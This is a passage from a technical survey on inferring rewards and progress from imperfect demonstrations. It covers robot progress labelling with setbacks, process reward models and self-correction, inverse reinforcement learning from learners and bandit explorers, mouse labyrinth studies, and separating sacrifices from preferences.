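Zhao and colleagues tried this on 150 demonstrations of flattening and folding clothes. They found a close match in another demonstration for 98% of frames. For 13.4% of frames, the corrected label fell by more than 0.02 over roughly the next 1.7 seconds, which they call a negative advantage. Nobody knows how many of these falls correspond to real setbacks, because the data include no true measure of progress. The limit of 0.3 also hides the worst losses. If a nearly folded shirt slides to the floor at 0.9, the frames that resemble it are near the start of other demonstrations. Those frames are too far from 0.9 to count as matches, so the fallen shirt may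 well keep its label of 0.9.

They then trained a robot policy with labels marking the 20% of frames with the largest gains, and asked for that kind of action when the robot ran. The policy succeeded in 142 of 180 trials (78.9%), compared with 131 (72.8%) for a policy trained without such labels. Eight of the 11 extra successes came from one of the six table surfaces. A difference this small could be due to chance. The comparison also can't separate the benefit of correcting the labels from the benefit of having advantage labels at all.

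Wang and colleagues use a rule to set how far the progress target falls during an error. Annotators divide each episode into stages, each worth a fixed share of the task, and mark the frames in which something is going wrong. The target rises evenly within a stage, falls at the same rate during an error (though never below zero), and then rises faster so that it still reaches the stage's final value by the last frame. Suppose a stage takes progress from 0.2 to 0.6 over 100 frames, and an error lasts from frame 40 to frame 60. The target rises to 0.36, falls to 0.28, and then climbs to 0.6 at twice the original rate.

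This avoids crediting the robot for time spent on a mistake, but how far the target falls depends on how long the error lasts rather than how much work is lost. Fumbling with a bottle for three seconds lowers the target more than dropping it in half a second. Wang and colleagues describe the targets as a proxy, and anyone who prefers another rule can still use the original annotations.

They used the targets to train a model called REMORA, which keeps a memory of earlier frames and outputs a probability for each of 201 levels of progress. REMORA then picks the likely level closest to its previous estimate, rather than averaging the levels as the predictor in the corridor did. On the bottle task, the average error was 3.3 percentage points with this rule, compared with 6.0 when using the median of the same probabilities. Because the rule favours continuity, the estimate may stay too high after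 a sudden loss of progress for as long as the old level still looks plausible.

For a data set of this size, there is little evidence about mistakes. Only one of the 196 parcel test episodes contains a mistake, as do 25 of the 120 bottle test episodes. Across all the bottle data, error frames make up only about 3% of the frames that belong to a stage, so a model could ignore every error and still score well. SARM, trained on the same targets, had a slightly larger average error on the bottles (3.5 points) but ordered the frames better, with a rank correlation of 0.978 against 0.959. Wang and colleagues also didn't train a model on targets without the falls, which would have shown what the falls contribute.

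### Only the direction

*Event2Reward* avoids the problem of depth by supplying only the direction of change. If a robot drops a cup on its way to a shelf, it is hard to say how much progress is left, but clearly there is less than before the drop. Annotators record four kinds of event: a stall, a loss followed by recovery, a loss that lasts until the recording ends, and an attempt that stops getting anywhere. For a loss followed by recovery, the penalty for each frame during the loss is

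$$\ell_t = \max\big(0,\; p_t - \min(p_a, p_r) + m\big)^2$$

Here p_t is the estimated progress in that frame, p_a the estimate before the loss, p_r the estimate after the recovery, and m a margin. If the estimates are 0.60 before and 0.55 after, and the margin is 0.05, the penalty is zero once the estimate for the cup on the table is below 0.50. Clean successes still get time labels.

One experiment directly tests whether the timing of a setback matters. The researchers further trained the same starting model in three ways: with time labels alone, with time labels plus preferences between whole trajectories, and with time labels plus event relations. They then used each resulting model's estimates to train robots on four simulated tasks. The robots' success rate, averaged over training, was 19.6% with time labels alone, 19.4% with preferences added and 36.7% with event relations added. Robometer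 also adds trajectory preferences to time labels, so this result supports the explanation of its weakness.

The time labels were necessary too. A model that continued training on relations alone got the direction right more often, but its estimates varied by only about 0.002 within a trajectory, too little to be useful as a reward. Even the combined model got only 54% of the comparisons right on unseen trajectories with a lasting loss, up from 42% with time labels alone. Surprisingly, this modest improvement nearly doubled success.

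After 30 minutes of practice on real robots, the success rate on three insertion tasks was 60.0% with *Event2Reward*, 37.8% with Robometer and 23.3% with a reward only for finishing. On three easier tasks, the rates were 90.0%, 81.7% and 66.7%. *Event2Reward* also uses potential-based shaping, a safeguard that ReTVL's imitation weights lack.

### Asking the demonstrator

The person who gave the demonstration usually knows whether they were making progress. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, set up a robot arm in a university lobby and asked 40 passers-by with no robot experience to steer it with a game controller and add a topping to an ice cream. The robot then replayed each demonstration, pausing ten times. At each pause, the participant said how complete the task was, from 0 to 100, and separately rated the robot's performance.

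Of the 40 participants, 34 succeeded, often indirectly. One gripped the jar badly, moved the arm back to the start and redid the whole task, and the progress reports reflect the restart. Others first poured a little topping to check their aim, which looks inefficient but isn't a mistake.

People also seem to report progress without penalizing earlier mistakes. In an online study, participants watched a tea-making robot fail to pick up a stirrer, stir with nothing, and go back for it. Their average progress score at the end was 94, compared with 92 for a flawless performance, while the average rating was 82, compared with 95 for the flawless one. Progress reports are therefore a good measure of the state of the task but a poor guide to which actions to copy.

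Yu and colleagues also used IRL to learn a reward function from the ice cream demonstrations. For 32 participants, the learned reward had an average correlation of 0.83 with reported progress and 0.19 with ratings. This is weaker support than it seems, because the learned reward isn't the participants' true objective, and elapsed time might correlate with it about as well if the reward and reported progress both mostly rose over time. Yu and colleagues didn't make that comparison.

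### Undoing a mistake or fetching the key

A demonstrator can backtrack to undo a mistake, as when pulling out a jammed peg, or as part of the plan, as when walking away from a locked door to fetch the key. Progress falls when the peg jams, and pulling it out restores that progress. But progress should rise throughout the trip to fetch the key. A method that lowers its progress estimate whenever the demonstrator backtracks will therefore discourage the robot from fetching the key.

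Playing videos backwards is the riskiest fix in this respect, because it teaches a model that reversed motion means lost progress. In the drawer task, the robot has to finish by closing the drawer, which looks much like a reversed video of opening it. A model can tell the two apart if it accounts for the object inside, but Robometer may often fail to do so, given its very low Memory-VOC.

Human annotators can make the distinction easily. Someone labelling the corridor for ReTVL wouldn't mark a keypoint on the way to the key, because the demonstrator isn't correcting anything. Those steps would therefore keep their rising time labels. The same goes for the error frames of Wang and colleagues and the events in *Event2Reward*, under whose instructions waiting required by the task doesn't automatically count as a stall.

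The trained model then has to make the distinction without the annotator. ReTVL's value model receives eight frames from one camera, covering less than two seconds. If the key is hidden in the person's pocket, the model can't tell whether the person is going to get the key or coming back with it. REMORA's memory is better suited to this, at least in principle, because it could retain the moment when the person picked up the key. Neither Qin and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report separate results for required retreats, so this remains untested.

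UR-VC has no annotators, but it can separate the two kinds of backtracking by how common they are. Everyone who crosses the corridor fetches the key, so the retreat appears in every demonstration at about the same time, and averaging leaves its rising labels mostly intact. On the route from the corridor table, the two visits to cell 0 have labels 0 and 6/9, too far apart for the program to mix up. Only the visits to cell −2, at 2/9 and 4/9, are close enough to be mixed up. If they merge, progress is flat for two steps around the key but never falls. A slip happens in only a few demonstrations and at different times, so averaging exposes it. The method would fail on a mistake that nearly everyone makes at the same point, because the mistake would look like part of the task.

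The repairs also differ on what counts as a setback. If a gripper closes on empty air, Qin and colleagues mark a retry and Wang and colleagues mark an error, so progress dips in both cases. *Event2Reward* treats the miss as no worse than a stall, because the robot never had the object and so lost nothing. That seems to describe the state better, but the dip is more useful for choosing which actions to imitate, because the robot should not copy a missed grasp.

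### Retreats in written reasoning

Language models that solve problems in writing also backtrack. In the game Countdown, a player combines a set of numbers to reach a target, using each number once. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives the example of reaching 10 from 2, 3 and 5. The search starts with 2 × 5 = 10, but the 3 is still unused, and adding or subtracting it gives 13 or 7. The search goes back and tries 2 × 3 = 6, which leads to 11 or 1. It then goes back again and finds 2 + 3 = 5 and 5 + 5 = 10. Distance to the target is as misleading here as in the corridor, because the first failed attempt starts by reaching 10, while the correct first step reaches only 5.

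Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether such detours are worth learning from in *Stream of Search (SoS)*. They trained one small language model on the shortest solutions to 500,000 Countdown problems, and another on full records of searches for solutions to the same problems, including the dead ends. Although only 57% of the searches found a solution, the model trained on them solved 51% of new problems, compared with 26% for the model trained on the shortest solutions.

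Part of this advantage comes from the chance to try again. An answer counted as correct if the solution appeared anywhere in the text, so the searching model could explore many branches, while the other model had learned to write a single path. But backtracking is meant to allow more attempts, and a model that has never been trained on examples of it is unlikely to do it. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes similar work in which researchers inserted wrong steps into training examples, each followed directly by a correction. High rates of wrong steps improved the results, although only in very small models.

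Reasoning that backtracks is harder to score. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and developers have often trained these models to assume that every step after an error is also wrong, which mirrors the monotonic progress assumption. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) builds its method on this rule and acknowledges that it fails when a later step can correct an earlier one. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) describes its score as dropping at the first error and staying low for the incorrect steps that follow. It presents this as a strength, but the behavior is right only if the solution never recovers.

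*Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested three publicly available process reward models on solutions that all reached the right answer. Some solutions had no errors, and others had an error that the model writing them later fixed. The best reward model classified 98% of the error-free solutions as correct, but only 88% of the self-corrected ones. The rate fell from 93% to 59% for the second reward model and from 79% to 27% for the third. A system that chose answers by these scores would tend to reject solutions in which a model had corrected its own mistakes.

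To fix this, they label a step after an error as wrong if it builds on the error, and as right if it corrects the error or starts a sound new approach. A model trained on such labels identified wrong and right steps better than five alternatives, with an F1 score of 0.83 against 0.77 for the next best (1 would be perfect). When it chose among 64 solutions to each problem in a standard mathematics test, 81.6% of its choices were correct, compared with 77.8% for the next best.

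Self-correction can also make a bad step look good. A common way to label a step automatically is to have a language model continue from it several times and call the step correct if any continuation reaches the right answer. A faulty step therefore gets labeled correct if a continuation repairs the error and reaches that answer. The labels also depend on which model writes the continuations. When Yang and colleagues used two different models, the labels agreed on only 79% of steps. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) has a language model read the rest of the solution and relabel a step as incorrect if later reasoning had to fix a flaw in it.

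*Rewarding Progress* (2024) proposes scoring each step by how much it changes the probability of eventually reaching a correct answer, so progress can fall and recover. If a wrong turn lowers the probability from 0.6 to 0.2, it scores −0.4, and if abandoning it restores the probability to 0.6, that step scores +0.4. Searching with these scores was more than 8% more accurate than searching with a model that scores only final answers, and 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient.

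The probability of success depends on which model is assumed to finish the solution, and *Rewarding Progress* recommends using a different model from the one being trained. In the Countdown example, the step 2 × 5 = 10 is correct arithmetic, so a correctness label would not penalize it. If the model that finishes the solution never backtracks, the step reduces the chance of success to zero, and undoing it restores that chance. If the model always backtracks out of dead ends and finds the solution, the probability stays at 1 throughout, and neither the step nor undoing it gets any score.

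## What can be learned from a demonstrator who is still exploring?

A robot operator who drops a bowl still knows where it belongs, but someone in a new job who tries both lunch stalls on the street doesn't yet know which one they like better. Their early choices help them find out, and an observer who assumes they are an expert will mistake every trial for a preference.

Suppose the newcomer eats at the noodle stall ten times and the soup stall ten times, decides that the noodles are better, and never buys soup again. An observer who uses the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 estimates the difference in reward as the logarithm of the ratio of visits. After 20 lunches the estimate is ln(10/10) = 0, so the newcomer seems to like both equally. After 100 lunches it is ln(90/10) ≈ 2.2, and after 1,000 it is ln(990/10) ≈ 4.6. The newcomer's preference hasn't changed since the 20th lunch, but the estimate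 keeps growing without limit. Throwing away the first 20 lunches would make the estimate infinite, because the remaining record would contain no soup.

### What exploring costs and what it reveals

Regret measures how much a learner loses by not choosing the best option from the start. If μ\* is the average reward of the best option and r_t is the reward at step t, the regret after T choices is

$$\text{Regret}_T = T\mu^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

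If noodles are worth 0.8 on average and soup 0.5, the newcomer's ten bowls of soup were worth about 3 less in total than ten bowls of noodles. This total regret doesn't grow afterwards, so the average regret per lunch falls from 0.15 after 20 lunches to 0.003 after 1,000. Researchers call a learner "no-regret" if this average shrinks towards zero. This condition is much weaker than monotonic progress, because the newcomer could do worse in the second week than in the first, or go back to the soup every few months to check, and still meet it as long as bad choices become rare enough.

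Exploring also produces evidence that an expert never provides. If someone eats noodles every day, an observer can't tell whether they find soup slightly worse or disgusting. In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) cite Russell's 1998 question of whether an observer could determine the reward "by observation during, rather than after, learning". Their idea is to use the time at which a learner gives up on an option as evidence of how bad it is. Ramponi and colleagues give the example of a driver learning a new racing circuit, who gets into dangerous situations that an expert would avoid, so an observer who has seen only the expert has no evidence about what to do in them.

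### Two successive policies

Jacq and colleagues imagine a French guest, Bob, who watches his Japanese friend Alice learn a board game. He can't ask about the rules because they share no language, but he can watch her strategy improve. The paper's method, Learning from a Learner, assumes that Alice is pursuing some reward and that each of her policies has a higher expected return than the one before. It uses both the order of the policies and how much each action's probability changed, whereas ranking her games by date would use only the order.

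For that, the observer needs a model of how a learner improves. Jacq and colleagues use soft policy improvement, in which the new policy π₂ favours actions that would have paid off under the old policy π₁:

$$\pi_2(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(Q^{\pi_1}(s,a)/\alpha\big)$$

This resembles the Boltzmann formula, with 1/α in place of β. But it uses the return from taking the action and then following the old policy, plus a bonus for randomness weighted by α, instead of Q\*, which assumes the best possible behaviour afterwards. A learner can therefore avoid a good option for a while because they don't yet know how to use it.

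For example, suppose a learner comes to a fork. The right-hand path leads to a prize worth 8. The left-hand path leads to box A, which contains a prize worth 10, and box B, which is empty. A beginner who picks at random everywhere gets 5 on average from going left, plus a randomness bonus of 0.7 if α = 1. Going right is better for this beginner, so after one soft improvement they go right 91% of the time. When they do go left, they now nearly always open box A.

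An observer who took this learner for an expert would conclude that the right-hand prize is worth 2.3 more than box A, when it is worth 2 less. Ranking by date would point the same way, because the share of trips that end at box A fell from 25% to 9%. Jacq and colleagues prove that an observer who knows both policies can undo the improvement step with

$$\bar r(s,a) = \alpha \ln \pi_2(a \mid s) + \alpha\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_1(\cdot \mid s')\,\|\,\pi_2(\cdot \mid s')\big)\big]$$

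KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here it measures how much the learner's behaviour changed in the next state, so the second term gives extra credit to actions that lead to places where the learner has just improved. With no discounting, the fork gives these numbers:

| Action | Old probability | New probability | Log of new probability | KL at the next state | Inferred reward |
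|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go right, take the prize | 50% | 90.9% | −0.09 | 0 | −0.09 |
| Go left | 50% | 9.1% | −2.40 | 4.31 | 1.91 |
| Open box A | 50% | 99.995% | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Open box B | 50% | 0.005% | −10.00 | 0 | −10.00 |

The inferred rewards for going left and opening A add up to 1.91, 2 more than for going right. Those for going left and opening B add up to −8.09, 8 less than for going right. Both differences are correct, even though none of the four inferred rewards matches the true one. The inferred reward differs from the true reward only by potential-based shaping, which doesn't change the best policy.

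### How well the observer does

Jacq and colleagues first tested the formula on a small grid world where they knew both of the learner's policies exactly. The first policy was random and scored −19.7, and the second scored 0.72. An agent trained on the reward inferred from that single improvement scored 5.68, the best possible score.

In practice the observer sees only actions and has to estimate the policies. The program fits a policy to each batch of the learner's behaviour and applies the formula to each successive pair. It then looks for one reward that explains all the improvements, allowing each pair its own shaping. In the second test, the observer received 1,000 state–action pairs per policy, and the learners used four different algorithms:

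| Learner's algorithm | Observer's score | Learner's best score | Improvements observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy iteration | 4.68 ± 0.24 | 4.18 | 3 |
| Soft value iteration | 4.73 ± 0.61 | 3.59 | 20 |
| Q-learning | 3.65 ± 0.78 | 3.99 ± 0.88 | 50 |
| Random improvements | 3.95 ± 0.49 | 1.76 ± 2.64 | 10 |

The observer beat the learner in three cases out of four, although it always assumed soft policy iteration and used the wrong α (0.7 instead of 0.3). With Q-learning it scored 3.65 against the learner's 3.99. Jacq and colleagues count this as a tie, which is fair given the spread over ten runs, but watching many improvements helped least in this case. This may be because Q-learning adjusts its estimate for one action at a time, so its successive policies need not get better. The large gain in the last row is less impressive because those learners' policies were mixtures of random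 behaviour and the optimal policy, so the demonstrations already contained some optimal behaviour.

On simulated robots, Jacq and colleagues scaled the scores so that the first policy the observer saw scored 0 and the last scored 1. The observer outperformed the last policy on Reacher, an arm that has to touch a target (1.54), and on HalfCheetah (1.40) and Ant (1.53). On Hopper, a one-legged robot, it scored −0.99, far worse than the first policy. Jacq and colleagues suspect that the inferred reward favoured lying on the ground because the robot fell over so often early in training. If so, the observer mistook the learner's frequent early behaviour for its goal, as the observer at the lunch stalls did.

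### Following the gradient

Ramponi and colleagues replace the assumption that every policy is better than the last with one about the direction of change. A list of numbers θ describes the learner's policy, and each update moves θ in the direction that raises the expected return J fastest:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta_t\, \nabla_\theta J(\theta_t)$$

The learning rate η_t sets the step size. A step that is too large can overshoot and leave the learner worse off, but the method still works.

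The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the observer has to find the weights. In the racing example, suppose two numbers describe the driver's policy, cornering speed and braking point. A weight of 1 on lap time would raise the speed by 2 units and leave the braking point unchanged. A weight of 1 on safety would lower the speed by 1 unit and move the braking point 1 unit earlier. If the driver's speed rises by 1 unit and the braking point moves 1 unit earlier, a weight of 1 on each feature explains the change exactly. With many updates and noisy estimates, no weights fit perfectly, so the observer picks the ones with the smallest squared error, which can be computed directly. If the learning rate is also unknown, the observer alternates between estimating it and estimating the weights. Only the ratios between weights are then meaningful, because doubling every weight and halving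 the learning rate predicts the same updates.

In a grid world with five kinds of terrain, the gradient method recovered the weights from all four learners that Ramponi and colleagues tried, including one that used Q-learning. Learning from a Learner failed on the one that did follow the gradient, and needed more updates from two of the others. The gradient method also found a good reward for Hopper, but that comparison was uneven. The gradient method only had to weight two features, the distance the robot moved and the size of its actions, while Learning from a Learner had to fit a neural network without being given those features.

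Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, use a neural network for the reward, which removes the need to choose features. A learner who keeps changing produces very little data from any one policy, so they pool neighbouring trajectories and treat them as the work of a single policy. A larger pool reduces sampling error but mixes in behaviour from earlier policies, and their error bound contains a term for each effect. But the observer has to know the learning rate, which has to be small.

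Neither version would account for the typist who switches from two fingers to ten. The gradient points to whatever small change helps most now, and a small change towards ten-finger typing makes the typist slower. Someone who accepts several weeks of slower typing to learn a better technique is planning ahead, which a model of small uphill steps leaves out.

### Reading the gap from the number of tries

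Guo and colleagues study the multi-armed bandit problem, the simplest setting in which someone has to explore. A person repeatedly picks one of several options and gets a random reward whose average depends only on the option. In the *inverse* bandit problem, an observer sees the picks but not the rewards, and has to estimate each option's average reward.

This is possible if the observer knows the demonstrator's rule for exploring. One standard rule is the upper confidence bound (UCB). For each option i, the demonstrator adds a bonus to the average reward so far, and picks the option with the highest total. In its most common form the bonus is

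$$C_i = \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln T}{n_i}}$$

where n_i is the number of times the demonstrator has tried the option and T is the total number of picks. The bonus is large for options with few tries, so the demonstrator gives them another chance. A bad option needs a large bonus to compete, and therefore gets fewer tries.

Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 tests of two ways to charge a battery, A and B, and scores each test from 0 to 1. The observer finds the last time the laboratory tested B before going back to A. At that test, B's average plus its bonus was at least as high as A's. Right afterwards, A's total was higher. The two totals must have been nearly equal, which means that the difference between the averages was nearly equal to the difference between the bonuses:

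$$\mu_A - \mu_B \approx C_B - C_A$$

The right-hand side depends only on the number of tests, so the observer can work out how much worse B is by counting tests, without seeing any results. If the laboratory had by then tested B 36 times and A 900 times, the bonuses were 0.62 and 0.12, so A is better by about 0.50. If it had tested B 100 times and A 841 times, the bonuses were 0.37 and 0.13, so A is better by only 0.24.

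The exact rule matters. Guo and colleagues show that a cruder estimate, based only on the total number of tries and the fact that worse options get fewer of them, has an error that doesn't shrink however long the observer watches. If the observer knows the form of the rule but not the size of the bonus, the estimates are correct up to a common factor. The observer can then tell that one option falls twice as far short of the best as another, but not how far either falls short.

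### The price of being informative

The error of the estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the demonstrator tried the worse option. Apart from a logarithmic factor, this is as good as if the observer had seen the n rewards and averaged them. Guo and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better, whatever rule the demonstrator follows. With two options whose averages differ by Δ, they express the result in terms of the demonstrator's regret:

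$$\text{error} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\Delta}{\text{Regret}}}$$

again up to constants and a logarithm. In the first battery example, 36 tests of an option that is worse by 0.5 cost a regret of 18, and the formula gives √(0.5/18), or about 0.17. To halve the error, the laboratory would have to test B four times as often, for a regret of 72. The faster a demonstrator settles on the best option, the less anyone can learn about the others.

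In simulations with two options, the squared error fell in proportion to the regret, as the theory predicts. Guo and colleagues also applied the method to 20 real charging protocols, using battery lifetimes generated from experimental data and physical simulations. The estimates improved as the record grew longer. Very bad options were harder to measure than mediocre ones, because the demonstrator stopped trying them sooner.

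Laboratories often use a published rule such as UCB, so it is reasonable to assume that the observer knows the rule in that setting. People choosing lunch don't follow a published rule, and Guo and colleagues note that people also choose partly at random. Their paper leaves demonstrators of that kind to later work.

### When the observer doesn't know the rule

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what remains if the observer knows only that the learner has vanishing average regret. They prove that the observer can still find good actions. Let f(T) be an upper limit on the learner's regret, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the observer predicts a reward at every step, and someone always takes the action that looks best under the latest prediction. In the stateless case, where the same choice comes up again and again, the observer can make predictions that keep that person's total regret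 to at most

$$1 + f(T)$$

To get this result, the observer predicts a reward of 1 for whatever the learner did last and 0 for everything else. Anyone who follows the predictions copies the learner one step late, so their regret is the learner's plus at most 1 for the first guess. If the learner's regret over T choices is at most √T, then over 10,000 choices the copy loses at most 101, or about 0.01 per choice. When there are several states, the observer remembers the last action in each, and the extra regret is at most the number of states. The guarantee holds, but the observer never outperforms the learner, and outperforming the learner was the goal of Learning from a Learner.

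The observer can't recover the sizes of the rewards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this with a learner who always takes the first action. That behaviour has zero regret if the first action is worth 1 and the others nothing, and also if all actions are worth the same. With two actions, the reward functions (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) are 0.71 apart, so at every step any prediction is off by at least 0.35 for one of them.

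Even a demonstrator who tries every option and learns from the results may not reveal how much worse one option is. In the "explore-then-commit" rule that Guo and colleagues describe, the demonstrator picks at random for a fixed period, then sticks with whichever option did best. A demonstrator who follows this rule is a no-regret learner. But if the newcomer has 1,000 lunches and picks at random for the first 100, they eat soup about 50 times whether it is slightly worse or much worse, because they decided in advance how long to explore.

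The two papers are therefore consistent, although one proves that reward sizes can be recovered and the other that they can't. Guo and colleagues can recover them because a known rule ties the amount of exploring to the size of the gap, a relationship that low regret alone doesn't imply.

*Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) considers an observer watching a learner that follows a no-regret rule the observer doesn't know. The observer tries to infer the learner's current beliefs about the average rewards instead of the averages themselves. The paper argues that these beliefs drive the learner's choices, so without further information the actions can reveal nothing else about rewards. If the soup stall had a bad fortnight while the newcomer was trying it, the observer would learn that the newcomer thinks poorly of the soup, but couldn't tell that the opinion is unfair.

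### Learners who keep making mistakes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues get a stronger result for a second kind of learner, one who chooses by the Boltzmann formula at every step, using an estimate of the rewards that becomes accurate over time. The observer takes the share p(a) of all past choices that went to each action and converts it back into a reward:

$$R(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\ln p(a) - \text{average of } \ln p \text{ over all actions}\Big) + \text{constant}$$

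This is the same calculation that went wrong at the lunch stalls, but here it converges to the true difference. Suppose noodles are really better by 1, β is 1, and the newcomer picks at random for the first 100 lunches and then switches to the right probabilities, 73% noodles and 27% soup. The estimated difference is 0.47 after 200 lunches, 0.89 after 1,000 and 0.99 after 10,000. The estimate approaches 1 because the random lunches make up a shrinking share of the record.

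The calculation works because this newcomer keeps buying soup. The other newcomer stopped, so the ratio of visits grew without limit. A learner with a fixed β who chooses the worse stall 27% of the time has an average regret of 0.27 per lunch forever, so they aren't a no-regret learner. An observer can infer how much worse the soup is from these permanent mistakes, much as they can from extra tests of the worse battery protocol.

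The guarantee requires the observer to know β and the sum of the rewards over all actions, and the error bound gets worse for actions that the learner rarely takes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues treat rewards as fixed numbers and leave open whether the results hold for random rewards, which are the normal case for Guo and colleagues. They also point out that their second learner isn't a realistic model of a person, because it ends up with perfect knowledge of the rewards and still chooses badly.

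### Mice in a labyrinth

A real explorer's rule and reward are unknown. In 2021, Rosenberg and colleagues recorded mice moving freely for seven hours in a dark labyrinth with 127 nodes (junctions and dead ends). Ten mice were thirsty and could get water at one dead end, while ten others weren't thirsty and had no water port. *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022) used these records to infer what the mice wanted from moment to moment.

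Their method assumes that a mouse has a few fixed "goal maps", each of which assigns a reward to every node, and that the weight on each map changes slowly during a trip:

$$r_t(s) = \sum_k w_{k,t}\, u_k(s)$$

Here u_k(s) is the reward of node s on map k, and w_{k,t} is the weight of that map at time t. The mouse chooses by the Boltzmann formula. For the thirsty mice, the method found a "water" map that had the larger weight at the start of a trip and a "home" map that had the larger weight after about six seconds. For the other mice, it found a home map and a second map, which Ashwood and colleagues call the "explore" map, that gave rewards at many nodes but not at the entrance. The model predicted held-out trips much better than methods with a single fixed reward.

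The explore map represents exploration as a preference for certain places. However, a mouse curious about a dead end has less reason to return once it knows what is there. Nothing in the model depends on whether the mouse has visited a node before, so the model can't distinguish curiosity about the maze from a liking for running through it. The difference would be easiest to see in the early trips, but Ashwood and colleagues removed roughly the first 25 for each animal by selecting groups of similar trips. They state that learning wasn't their focus.

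The selection of trips also affected the results for the thirsty mice. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed the same animals in stretches of 500 moves, whereas earlier work had selected similar trips of about 20 moves. Its model allowed a mouse to switch between rewards, and the analysis found three: water, home and explore. The thirsty mice had apparently been exploring all along, but on trips that the earlier work left out.

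Ke and colleagues also let the reward depend on the previous node. In explore mode, a mouse already at the water port got a reward of 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying. The port gave water at most once every 90 seconds, so leaving was sensible. This reward for leaving may stand in for missing information. The model doesn't include how long ago the mouse drank, and a mouse that only wanted water would also leave an empty port.

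Ke and colleagues justify treating the mice as optimal by citing the finding that the animals learned the best route to the water within the first hour. However, their model predicted unseen behaviour even better when the reward depended on three or four recent nodes instead of two, and they suggest that the mice may not have known the whole labyrinth, even if they knew one route well. The *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) learns from the data how much history matters. It also settles on three intentions for the thirsty mice and interprets the third as exploration. The task has only two visible goals, water and home, so that label is an interpretation of whatever behaviour the first two intentions don't explain.

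Geadah and Pillow (2025), in *Inferring single-animal learning objectives in mice decision-making*, study how mice learn when they have to choose between two alternatives. They warn that theories of ideal learners often make assumptions that don't fit how animals learn in experiments. Applying the battery calculation to a mouse would raise the same problem, because an observer can infer a dead end's value from the number of visits only with the right rule for how mice explore.

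## How can a sacrifice be told apart from a taste for the cost?

Unlike an explorer, someone making a sacrifice usually knows what they want, but they give something up first and the benefit comes later or out of sight. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of a person who picks vegetables over ice cream. An assistant should cook vegetables more often if she enjoys them, but look for a healthier ice cream if she dislikes them and eats them for her health.

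Let G be what a goal is worth to someone and C what they give up to reach it, with C negative if they enjoy getting there. If they go ahead, an observer learns only that G > C. This is consistent with a valuable goal that requires a large sacrifice, and also with a worthless goal that is pleasant to pursue. To tell these cases apart, the observer needs independent evidence about C.

### Ninety-nine dull days

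Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does boring work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal predicts all of them if it has every detail of the plan right. But if it wrongly predicts that the person will take two days off, its accuracy falls to 98%, below that of the model with the wrong objective. To be more accurate than that model, it must predict more than 99% of the days correctly, or more than 99.9% for a 1,000-day plan.

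Counting correct days is a crude test. Log-score adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gave to what actually happened. Suppose the enjoyment model gives boring work a probability of 99% every day, which is the best constant for this record. Its score is 99 ln 0.99 + ln 0.01 = −5.6, with most of the loss on the last day. A goal-based model that gives the right action 95% every day scores higher, at −5.1, and it would break even at 94.6%. Log-score therefore penalises mild uncertainty less than counting does, but it penalises confident mistakes more. If the goal-based model gives the person's actual behaviour only 5% on two of the days, it loses 6.0 on those days alone.

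Longer plans still favour the enjoyment model, even though it is wrong. Over n days it loses about 1 + ln n, which is 5.6 for 100 days and 7.9 for 1,000. Going from 100 days to 1,000 therefore adds only 2.3 to its loss, but gives the goal-based model ten times as many chances to be wrong and raises that model's break-even point to 99.2%.

Steinhardt and Evans raise an objection to their own argument. Someone who understands the goal can also predict details, such as how a student studies, and these predictions should improve the correct model's log-score. They call this reasonable, but reply with an example from language modelling. In linguistic theory, sentences have a tree structure, yet models built on trees predicted the next word worse than n-gram models, which use only the last few words. Language models have since learned much long-range structure by predicting text, without built-in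 trees. This supports their point that the theoretically correct model need not predict best, but it also suggests that a flexible model with enough data can learn structure that rarely matters to a prediction.

A better test is to change the situation. If a short-cut to the goal appears on day 50, the enjoyment model predicts that the person will carry on with the boring work. Someone who takes the short-cut reaches the same goal, so G cancels:

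$$G - C_{\text{short}} > G - C_{\text{long}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad C_{\text{long}} > C_{\text{short}}$$

This one choice shows that the extra work was a sacrifice, which the 99 days could not show. Steinhardt and Evans similarly propose focusing on the predictions most closely tied to the reward.

Ordinary records seldom contain such evidence, because online services have far more short snapshots of many people than long histories of individuals. If a service records one random day from each of 1,000 people on a 100-day plan, about ten records show someone reaching the goal, and nothing connects those ten to the other 990.

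### What a clip leaves out

The same confusion arises when people compare short clips, because they also consider what will happen after the clip ends. Suppose clip A costs 3 and ends in a state worth 10, while clip B earns 1 and ends in a state worth 0. A might show a week of study and B a week off. The summed-reward model, which T-REX also uses, counts only what happens within the clips:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(-3-1)}} = 0.018$$

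Adding the values of the end states gives A a total of 7 and B a total of 1, and the probability becomes 0.998.

If people choose A 99.8% of the time, a learner that fits summed rewards must set A's total 6 higher than B's. If it correctly sets B's total at 1, it sets A's at 7, when the true total is −3. The learner therefore treats the cost as good, and more data of the same kind makes it more certain.

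Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, model people as choosing by the "bootstrapped return", which is the clip's rewards plus the value of its last state:

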